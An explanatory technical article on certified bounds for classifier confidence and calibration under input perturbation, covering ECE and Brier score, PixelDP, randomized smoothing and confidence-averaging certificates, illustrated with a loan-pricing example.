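# Certified bounds on classifier confidence and calibration under input perturbation

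## Confidence, calibration and what a certificate proves

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. A small, deliberate change to the input can make a neural network switch to a wrong class, or distort its confidence while the class stays the same. Research on certified confidence and calibration aims to prove limits on how large this distortion can be, both for a single input and for a whole dataset.

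### Scores, labels and confidence

A neural network with $K$ classes computes one raw score $s_k$ per class. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The predicted label $F(x)$ is the class with the largest $f_k(x)$, and the confidence $z(x)$ is that largest value. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. This calculation does not guarantee that 0.67 is a true probability, so we have to measure whether predictions with that confidence are correct about 67% of the time.

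A lender will serve as the running example. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a hypothetical company that grants loans to the applicants for whom its model predicts repayment with the highest confidence, and an attacker who wants to bankrupt it by getting future defaulters into that group. Suppose the lender also prices every loan by predicted default risk. Its model has two classes, "repay" and "default", so a prediction of "repay" with confidence 0.90 means a default risk of 0.10, and a prediction of "default" with confidence 0.65 means a risk of 0.65.

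Real lenders price roughly this way. In *Examining the Relationship Between Loan Pricing and Credit Risk*, Abdymomunov, Elul and colleagues (2025) fitted simple default models to 1.25 million large US mortgages and 284,914 credit card accounts. Interest spreads at origination rose with predicted default risk, though much of the variation in rates remained unexplained.

Suppose the lender recovers nothing after a default and pays nothing for its funds. To break even on one-year loans with default probability $p$, it must charge interest of $p/(1-p)$, which is 5.3% for a 5% risk and 11.1% for a 10% risk. If it charges 5.3% when 10% of borrowers default, it loses about 5 on every 100 it lends.

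### Calibration and two ways to measure it

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. In the standard example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid z = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

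Bank regulation uses a closely related definition. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and Treatment Defaulted Exposures* require estimated default probabilities to correspond to the long-run average default rate.

The definition above concerns only the class the model predicts, known as the top label. According to *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), the usual practice for two-class problems is to compare the probability of one fixed class (here, default) with how often that class occurs. For problems with many classes, *V-ECE* (2026) lists several notions of calibration, from top-label calibration to canonical calibration, which concerns the whole vector of scores. Research on certified calibration has mostly kept to the top label.

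The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In a finite dataset hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so the usual estimate sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width and compares averages within each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is their mean confidence. The top-label Brier score needs no bins. With $c_i = 1$ for a correct prediction and $c_i = 0$ for a wrong one, it is

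$$\text{TLBS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Five invented loans show both measures at work.

| Applicant | Predicted label | Confidence $z$ | Outcome | Correct $c$ | $(c-z)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repay | 0.95 | repaid | 1 | 0.0025 |
| B | repay | 0.90 | repaid | 1 | 0.0100 |
| C | repay | 0.85 | defaulted | 0 | 0.7225 |
| D | repay | 0.75 | repaid | 1 | 0.0625 |
| E | default | 0.65 | repaid | 0 | 0.4225 |

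The last column adds up to 1.22, so the Brier score is 1.22/5 = 0.244. The ECE here uses five bins of width 0.2. Applicants A, B and C fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1, with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 2/3, a gap of 0.233. D and E fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 1/2, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.20 = 0.22.

With ten bins of width 0.1, the same five loans give an ECE of 0.34. Five predictions are far too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of bins also affects the ECE on real data. For this reason, *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) calls the binned estimate notoriously unreliable as a stand-in for the classifier's true calibration error. Any limit on a binned ECE therefore also depends on the dataset and the choice of bins.

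The Brier score mixes calibration with how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives confidence 0.8 to ten predictions and gets eight of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it had given confidence 0.9 to the same ten, the score would have been 0.17. Only the extra 0.01, the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.8, comes from miscalibration. A model scores 0 only if it is right and fully confident every time.

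### Accuracy and calibration are separate

An accurate model can be badly calibrated, and neither accuracy nor calibration determines the other. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-class example. Suppose a model predicts class 1 for every input with confidence 0.5, breaking the tie in favour of class 1. If every true label is 1, the accuracy is 1 and the ECE is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. If every true label is 0, the accuracy is 0 and the ECE is |0 − 0.5|, again 0.5. If every true label is 1 and the model's confidence is raised to 1, the accuracy is still 1 but the ECE drops to 0.

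In the lending case, a lender using the model with accuracy 1 and ECE 0.5 approves only people who repay, but prices each loan as if the borrower had a 50% chance of defaulting, so it would lose all its customers to competitors. A lender using the model with accuracy 0 and the same ECE approves only people who default, at prices that cover only half of them defaulting. Because the ECE takes absolute values, it does not distinguish too little confidence from too much.

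The separation also appears in trained networks. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the five-layer network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

### Perturbations, norms and radii

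An input perturbation is a change $\gamma$ added to an input $x$, so that the classifier receives $x + \gamma$. A norm measures its size. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, $\|\gamma\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \gamma_i^2}$, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. If an applicant shifts two entries in the application by 0.3 and 0.4 (in the model's standardized units), the perturbation has ℓ2 norm 0.5 and ℓ∞ norm 0.4.

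The perturbation radius $R$ is the largest perturbation norm considered, and all inputs within $R$ of $x$ form a ball around it. Radii in different norms are not comparable. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 1/255, a single step of brightness, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 but an ℓ2 norm of 0.22.

### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches for a harmful perturbation within the radius. If it finds one, the harm that perturbation causes is a lower bound on the worst case. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within the radius, so it gives an upper bound on the worst-case harm.

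The simplest certificate is for a linear model. Suppose the lender's model computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and gives "repay" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most $R$ changes the score by at most $\|w\|_2 R$. If $\|w\|_2 = 1.5$ and $R = 0.2$, an applicant with score 2.2, and thus confidence 0.90, keeps a score between 1.9 and 2.5. The confidence then stays between 0.87 and 0.92, and the label stays "repay" because the score is still positive. The break-even interest rate, 11.1% for the unperturbed application, stays between 8.2% and 15.0%. The lower bound on confidence is tight, because an attacker can reach it by moving the application a distance $R$ in the direction opposite to $w$.

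A classifier's score can change by at most the radius times the steepest slope anywhere in the ball around the input $x$. For a deep network, finding that slope is intractable in general. Measuring the slope only at $x$ takes little computation, but the resulting estimate can be far too low if the function bends sharply nearby. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, found a computable upper bound on the slope for networks with one hidden layer, and trained a network to keep that bound small. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. A strong attack with ℓ∞ radius 0.1 raised the error to about 16%, and the certificate proved that no attack of that size could raise it above 35%, so the true worst-case error lies between those two figures.

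A high certified error bound may reflect a weak proof rather than a weak network. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied a rival certification method to the same network, it could guarantee only an error below 99%. That bound is as valid as the one from their own method, but it is nearly useless. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing exact robustness is coNP-hard, and no efficient general method is known for such problems. Researchers therefore report an attack result, a certificate or both, and the gap between the two measures what remains unknown. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over random noise, extends certificates to networks of almost any design, but its guarantees hold with a stated high probability rather than with certainty.

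Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a guarantee of a stable label does not imply a correct label. Their example is a classifier that outputs the same class with the same score for every input, which makes it certifiable everywhere but useless. A certificate also cannot be used to detect whether someone tampered with the input before it arrived. If an applicant has falsified an application, the lender's certificate covers the ball around the falsified version. If the falsification was smaller than the radius, the honest application lies inside that ball and would have received the same label. The certificate does not help against larger changes, or against kinds of change that the norm measures poorly, such as rotating an image.

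### Three separate guarantees

Different people at the lender need different things proved.

A loan officer who approves or declines applications needs the label to stay the same under perturbation. The label guarantee states that $F(x+\gamma) = F(x)$ for every $\|\gamma\| \le R$. It protects accuracy, and most of the certification literature has focused on it, but it gives almost no protection to a loan price based on the model's confidence. With two classes, a fixed label only keeps the confidence at 0.5 or above, so an applicant's predicted default risk could rise from 5% to 49% while the label remained "repay". Fillioux and colleagues note that a model can stay correct while its confidence becomes arbitrarily too high or too low.

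Whoever sets the interest rate on a single loan, and the borrower who pays it, need a confidence guarantee: two numbers $l$ and $u$ such that

$$l \le z(x+\gamma) \le u \quad \text{for every } \|\gamma\| \le R$$

The range from 0.87 to 0.92 in the linear example is a certified bound on confidence. It limits how much tampering can misprice that applicant's loan. It does not establish whether 0.90 was the right confidence to begin with, because a single loan either defaults or does not, and calibration is meaningful only over many loans.

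The risk department answers for the whole loan book. Abdymomunov and colleagues found that among 586 US bank holding companies between 2008 and 2019, 1% higher average credit losses were associated with only 0.6% higher interest and fee income, so prices made up for only part of the losses. The department therefore needs a calibration guarantee, which is a number $B$ such that the ECE over the dataset stays at or below $B$ even if an attacker perturbs every application by up to $R$. Emde and colleagues argue that without this guarantee the lender can underestimate its risk and meet unexpected defaults, or overestimate it and lose business to cheaper rivals. They add that a lender which monitors calibration may have to withdraw its model when the figures look abnormal, so an attacker could shut the model down without changing any predicted label. Attacks on calibration have since shown that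 the danger is practical.

Bounds on each applicant's confidence cannot be turned into a bound on calibration error by taking the worst case for each applicant separately. The ECE also depends on how the confidences move together and where the bin edges lie. Suppose certificates for the five loans, which have an ECE of 0.22 and a Brier score of 0.244, fix every predicted label and let each confidence move by at most 0.05. If confidence falls by 0.05 for every correct prediction and rises by 0.05 for every wrong one, the Brier score rises to 0.2845, but the ECE, with the same five bins, falls to 0.21. If confidence instead falls by 0.05 for A, B and C and rises by 0.05 for D and E, applicant C, at 0.80, drops into the lower bin. The ECE then rises to 0.31, while the Brier score falls to 0.2405.

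A calibration guarantee does not protect individual borrowers. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, an attacker could shift the classifier's confidence for one applicant by 0.4 while changing the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.0002.

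## 2019: guarantees from averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing limits how fast a classifier's output can change as its input changes. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs them through the network and averages the results. The original network is called the base classifier, and the averaged version is called the smoothed classifier. The guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier, because smoothing leaves the base classifier unchanged.

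### Overlapping noise clouds

Suppose that noise $\eta$, whose entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, is added to a loan application $x$. The noisy copies $x+\eta$ form a cloud around $x$. If the applicant changes the application by $\gamma$, the cloud shifts to $x+\gamma$ and keeps its shape. When $\gamma$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds mostly overlap, so the network receives nearly the same mix of inputs from each. However erratic the network is, its average output cannot differ much between the two clouds.

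The two clouds differ only along the direction of $\gamma$, so the number of entries in the input does not affect the overlap. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\gamma\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a change of length 0.1, this comes to 0.16. So if the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "repay", it must also give that label to at least 74% of the noisy copies of the altered application.

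### PixelDP: a guarantee from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, a paper published at a security conference in 2019, produced the first certificates of this kind for large networks. They borrowed the mathematics of differential privacy, a framework for publishing results computed from a database without revealing much about any single record. A randomized computation $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases $d$ and $d'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

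$$P(M(d)\in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\,P(M(d')\in S) + \delta$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, changing one record hardly changes the distribution of outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and called two images neighbours if they lie within a distance $L$ of each other. They named the method PixelDP. If $A_k(x)$ is the score between 0 and 1 that the noisy network gives to class $k$, then for every perturbation $\gamma$ of norm at most $L$

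$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_k(x+\gamma)] + \delta$$

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds $t$. The privacy inequality applies at each threshold, and integrating it over an interval of length 1 adds at most $\delta$.

The inequality still holds when $x$ and $x+\gamma$ trade places, so it bounds each expected score from both sides. The predicted label $k$ cannot change if its lower bound stays above the upper bound of every other class, which is the case when

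$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\epsilon}\max_{i\neq k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta$$

Gaussian noise added directly to the input needs a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\,L/\epsilon$ to cover perturbations up to length $L$, with $\epsilon$ at most 1. Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes $\sigma$ about 2.54 times $L$, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ covers perturbations up to length 0.099. For an applicant whose average score for "repay" is 0.9, the privacy inequality guarantees that the average stays above (0.9 − 0.05)/e = 0.31. This bound is valid but loose, since the overlap argument guarantees 0.74 at the same distance.

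PixelDP's strength was that it could be applied to many networks, including large ones. The noise can also be added after the network's first layer, provided the designer limits how much that layer magnifies a perturbation, and the guarantee holds regardless of what follows the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues used this property to protect Inception, a large image classifier from Google, by placing a small noisy network in front of it. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A version built for $L = 0.1$ classified 68.3% of test photographs correctly, against 77.5% for the unprotected network. Its certified accuracy was 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09.

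They also tried replacing the scores with votes, where each noisy copy contributed 1 to its top class and 0 to the rest. This raised certified accuracy, partly because votes push the class averages further apart and partly because statistical bounds are tighter for a share of votes than for an average of arbitrary scores.

### The tight certificate for labels

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked with votes from the start. They dropped differential privacy and found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. If $F$ is the label of the base classifier, the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes:

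$$G(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\bigl(F(x+\eta) = c\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $A$ be the winning class, with vote share $p_A$, and let $B$ be the runner-up, with share $p_B$. We know these shares around $x$ but not around $x+\gamma$. In the proof, we therefore find the worst case, which is the base classifier that gives $A$ the smallest share around $x+\gamma$ among all those that give $A$ a share of $p_A$ around $x$.

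Choosing a base classifier here means choosing the region of inputs that it labels $A$. The region must contain a fraction $p_A$ of the original cloud, and in the worst case it contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible. This worst region collects the points where the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original cloud's density is lowest, stopping when it holds a fraction $p_A$ of the original cloud. Any other region with the same fraction swaps some of these points for points with higher ratios, so it contains more of the shifted cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical tests.

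For two Gaussian clouds, the density ratio at a point $v$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\gamma\cdot(v-x) - \|\gamma\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio depends on $v$ only through $\gamma\cdot(v-x)$, which measures how far $v$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the perturbation. The points with the lowest ratios therefore fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\gamma$. The worst-case base classifier is linear.

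The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of $\gamma$, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the half-space holds a fraction $p_A$ of the original cloud if its boundary lies at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Moving the centre of the cloud by $\gamma$ brings it closer to the boundary by $\|\gamma\|_2$, which leaves $A$ with a share of at least

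$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\gamma\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same argument in the opposite direction, the share of $B$ rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\gamma\|_2/\sigma)$. Class $A$ is sure to win as long as its smallest possible share exceeds the largest possible share of $B$. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, we can compare the expressions inside it, and solving for $\|\gamma\|_2$ shows that the label is constant for every perturbation shorter than

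$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and the network labels 90% of an applicant's noisy copies "repay" and 10% "default". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, so $R = 0.125 \times 2.56 = 0.32$. The guaranteed share of votes for "repay" falls as the perturbation grows:

| Length of perturbation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
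|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible share for "repay" | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

For the same applicant and the same noise, the PixelDP condition certifies a radius of only 0.098, even with the best choice of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. A bound that Li and colleagues derived from information theory in 2018 lies between the two.

The gap also appears in recent networks. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One version added Gaussian noise to the input and used the smoothing certificate, and the other added Laplace noise after the first layer and used a PixelDP-style certificate. Both were about 81% accurate, but at radius 0.05 the certified accuracy was 75.75% for the smoothed version and 51.65%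 for the PixelDP-style version. The versions also differ in the type and placement of the noise, so the proof may not account for the whole difference.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that $R$ is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee. For any perturbation $\gamma$ longer than $R$, some base classifier has the observed vote shares around $x$, but its smoothed version returns a different label at $x+\gamma$. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. For example, they constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one of its inputs.

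### Estimating the vote share

The derivation treats $p_A$ as known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then classify 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the network predicts that class. Reusing the first copies would bias the estimate upward, because the class was chosen for its high count in them.

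If $k$ of $n$ copies vote for the class, then $k/n$ may overstate the true share, and the certificate would be too large. Cohen and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson lower limit, which is the smallest share that remains plausible given the count. As Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it, the limit is

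$$\underline{p_A} = \inf\{\,p : P(\text{Binomial}(n,p) \ge k) > \alpha\,\}$$

The true share lies below this limit with probability at most $\alpha$, usually set to 0.001. If the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 copies "repay", the lower limit is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.316, close to the ideal 0.320. If it labels 90 of 100 copies "repay", the limit is 0.775 and the radius drops to 0.19.

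*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals risk overestimation when probabilities are extreme or samples are small. For example, the textbook normal interval has zero width when every vote agrees, so it would put $p_A$ at exactly 1 and certify an infinite radius.

With more than two classes, the formula also needs an upper limit on $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues set it to $1-\underline{p_A}$, as if every remaining vote went to a single rival, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. They observed that most of the remaining votes tend to go to one runner-up, so this shortcut usually reduces the radius only slightly. It fails when the votes are widely spread. For example, with shares of 0.45 for the winner and 0.20 for the runner-up, the full formula gives a radius of 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.25$,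 while the shortcut certifies nothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula helps most at high noise levels, but that its statistical limits require more care because the estimates of $p_A$ and $p_B$ are dependent.

If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains, returning no certificate. For example, a class that wins 50,300 of 100,000 votes has a lower limit of about 0.498, so the procedure abstains even though the class won a majority.

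A deployed smoothed classifier also has to sample for each prediction, and it abstains when the two leading classes are too close to separate. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test with $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier abstained on 12% of images when it sampled 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it sampled 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius $R$, which may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier often abstains. The lender might then have to review the application by hand, though it would not approve the wrong applicant.

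The result is a proven bound, except that for each input the sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate. Because a few certificates may be false, the certified accuracy over a test set is an estimate. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that turns it into a lower bound with its own error probability. For a test on 500 images, with both error probabilities at 0.1%, the correction lowers the certified accuracy by about one percentage point.

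### Why the radius has a ceiling

Suppose all $n$ noisy copies vote for the same class. A true share of $p$ produces this outcome with probability $p^n$, so the Clopper–Pearson limit is the value at which $p^n = \alpha$, or $\alpha^{1/n}$. No count can push the lower limit any higher. The largest radius that sampling can certify is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

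For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit is 0.99993, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed 0.95, even if the base classifier returns the same label for every input.

The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of samples. The lender's linear model gives the application a score of 2.2 and has $\|w\|_2 = 1.5$, so the application lies 2.2/1.5 = 1.47 from the decision boundary, and no shorter perturbation can change the label. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves the labels of a two-class linear classifier unchanged and that the formula gives exactly this distance when the exact vote shares are known. But at $\sigma = 0.25$, only about two noisy copies in a billion would fall on the "default" side. A sample of 100,000 votes would almost certainly be unanimous and certify a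 radius of 0.95. Certifying a radius of 1.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and certifying 1.47 would take about three billion.

The table shows the ceiling in Cohen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. It gives certified accuracy in percent at several radii, with the ceiling for each noise level in the last column.

| Noise $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
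| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 3.81 |

At $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0. The drop is due to the number of samples, and some of the images certified at 0.75 may well be robust at 1.0. Voráček showed that randomizing the Clopper–Pearson limit makes the drop less abrupt, and that adaptive sampling can reduce the computation needed.

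More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy, because the network must classify noisy inputs. In a CIFAR-10 image, which contains 3,072 numbers, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, many times longer than any perturbation it can guard against. Ordinary networks aren't trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on them. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, their smoothed classifier was 67% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor.

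### What a vote leaves out

The certificate guarantees the label, and the vote share behind it measures how stable that label is under noise. Neither shows how confident the network was. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much in the vote as one made with 99%.

Suppose two applicants each receive "repay" on 95% of their noisy copies. With $\sigma = 0.25$, both get a certified radius of 0.41. For one applicant, the network's confidence in those votes is 0.99, which implies a default risk of 1% and a break-even interest rate of about 1%. For the other, it is 0.51, which implies a default risk of 49% and a break-even rate of 96%. Kumar and colleagues preserved this difference by averaging the confidence scores instead of the votes.

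## 2020: lower and upper bounds on confidence

Kumar and colleagues found that a large certified radius does not reliably indicate high confidence. They used two networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, and plotted each image's certified radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ against its softmax score. The two correlated very little. On CIFAR-10, some images had scores above 0.7 but radii below 0.2, while others had scores below 0.4 but radii above 0.5. On ImageNet, some images had scores below 0.1 but radii above 0.9, close to the maximum of 0.95 that sampling allows.

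ImageNet's 1,000 classes make that last combination possible. A class with a score of 0.08 can come first in every noisy copy if hundreds of other classes split the remaining 0.92, and a vote records only which class came first. One reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper thought the plot did show some correlation. Kumar and colleagues agreed, but called it weak.

### Averaging scores instead of votes

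Kumar and colleagues kept the Gaussian noise and changed what they averaged. Each noisy copy contributes the network's score for a class, where a vote would contribute 0 or 1:

$$\bar f_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_k(x+\eta)\bigr], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest average score, and its confidence is that average, $\bar z(x) = \max_k \bar f_k(x)$. The two applicants each receive "repay" on 95% of their noisy copies, the first with confidence 0.99 in those copies and the second with 0.51. If "repay" scores 0.4 on the remaining 5%, the first applicant has a smoothed confidence of 0.96 and the second 0.50, although their certified radii for the label were the same.

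Averages and votes can also produce different labels. Suppose the classifier gives "repay" a score of 0.55 on 60% of an applicant's copies and 0.10 on the other 40%. "Repay" wins the vote, but its average score is only 0.37, so averaging predicts "default" with confidence 0.63. A lender that takes its labels from votes and its confidences from averages has to check that both refer to the same class.

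### The mean-only bound

Suppose we know that a class has an average score of $p$ around $x$, and that every score lies between 0 and 1. We want the lowest average score the class could have around $x+\gamma$.

In the worst case, the base classifier concentrates its score on the points that become rarest when the noise cloud shifts. No point can hold a score above 1. If a classifier has intermediate scores, we can lower its average around $x+\gamma$ by moving score from points that stay common to points that become rare, until almost every point holds either 0 or 1. The worst base classifier therefore gives a score of 1 on a half-space and 0 outside it, just as in the proof for votes. The calculation is also the same, and for every perturbation of length at most $R$ it gives

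$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \bar f_k(x+\gamma) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the mean-only bound. For $p = 0.9$ and $R = \sigma$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. Subtracting 1 gives $\Phi(0.28) = 0.61$, and adding 1 gives $\Phi(2.28) = 0.99$. So if the lender uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and an applicant has a smoothed default risk of 10%, a change of length 0.25 could put the risk between 1% and 39%. The break-even interest rate, 11.1% for the original application, could then be between 1.1% and 64%.

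The interval is wide, but it improves on PixelDP, which also bounded average scores. At a distance of 0.099 with the same noise, PixelDP guarantees this applicant an average score of at least 0.31, while the mean-only bound guarantees at least 0.81.

### The same bound from a limit on slopes

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, had already proved a lemma that implies the mean-only bound. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $d$ never changes its output by more than $Ld$. For noise with $\sigma = 1$ and any score between 0 and 1, their lemma states that $\Phi^{-1}(\bar f_k(x))$ is 1-Lipschitz. For general $\sigma$ the constant becomes $1/\sigma$, so

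$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\bar f_k(x+\gamma)\bigr) - \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\bar f_k(x)\bigr)\right| \le \frac{\|\gamma\|_2}{\sigma}$$

Since $\Phi$ is increasing, applying it to the two ends of this range gives the lower and upper limits.

The proof finds the steepest slope that a smoothed score can have. With $\sigma = 1$ and $X$ a standard Gaussian vector, the slope in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is

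$$u\cdot\nabla \bar f_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_k(x+X)\,(X\cdot u)\bigr]$$

Scores at points ahead of $x$ in the direction $u$ add to this average, and scores at points behind it subtract from it. Among base classifiers with average score $p$, the slope is therefore steepest for the one that gives a score of 1 to the points farthest ahead, those with $X\cdot u \ge -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and 0 to the rest. This maximum slope is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi(t) = e^{-t^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the Gaussian density. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\bar f_k)$ is the slope of $\bar f_k$ divided by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so it is at most 1.

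The largest possible slope is $0.40/\sigma$ at an average score of 0.5, $0.18/\sigma$ at 0.9 and $0.03/\sigma$ at 0.99, so an average close to 0 or 1 can change only slowly at first. Salman and colleagues also proved a simpler lemma that limits the slope to $0.80/\sigma$ everywhere. For the applicant with an average of 0.9, it guarantees only 0.10 at $R = \sigma$, compared with 0.61 from the sharper lemma. The simpler lemma also cannot certify a label beyond a radius of $0.63\,\sigma$, however far the winning class leads.

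One reviewer pointed out that the mean-only bound follows immediately from the sharper lemma, and that Salman and colleagues had already discussed averaging scores. Kumar and colleagues used the mean-only bound as a baseline to improve on. According to the final assessment of their paper, reviewers debated its novelty but agreed that using the whole distribution of scores was worth publishing.

### The distribution-based bound

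The worst case for the mean-only bound is a network that gives every noisy copy a confidence of either 0 or 1. The sampled scores often rule this out.

If half of an applicant's noisy copies get a "repay" score of 0.6 and the other half get 1.0, the average is 0.8. At $R = \sigma$ the mean-only limits are 0.44 and 0.97, so the bound does not guarantee that the label stays "repay". But the lower limit comes from a hypothetical network that gives 20% of the copies a score of 0, while the lender's network gave every copy at least 0.6.

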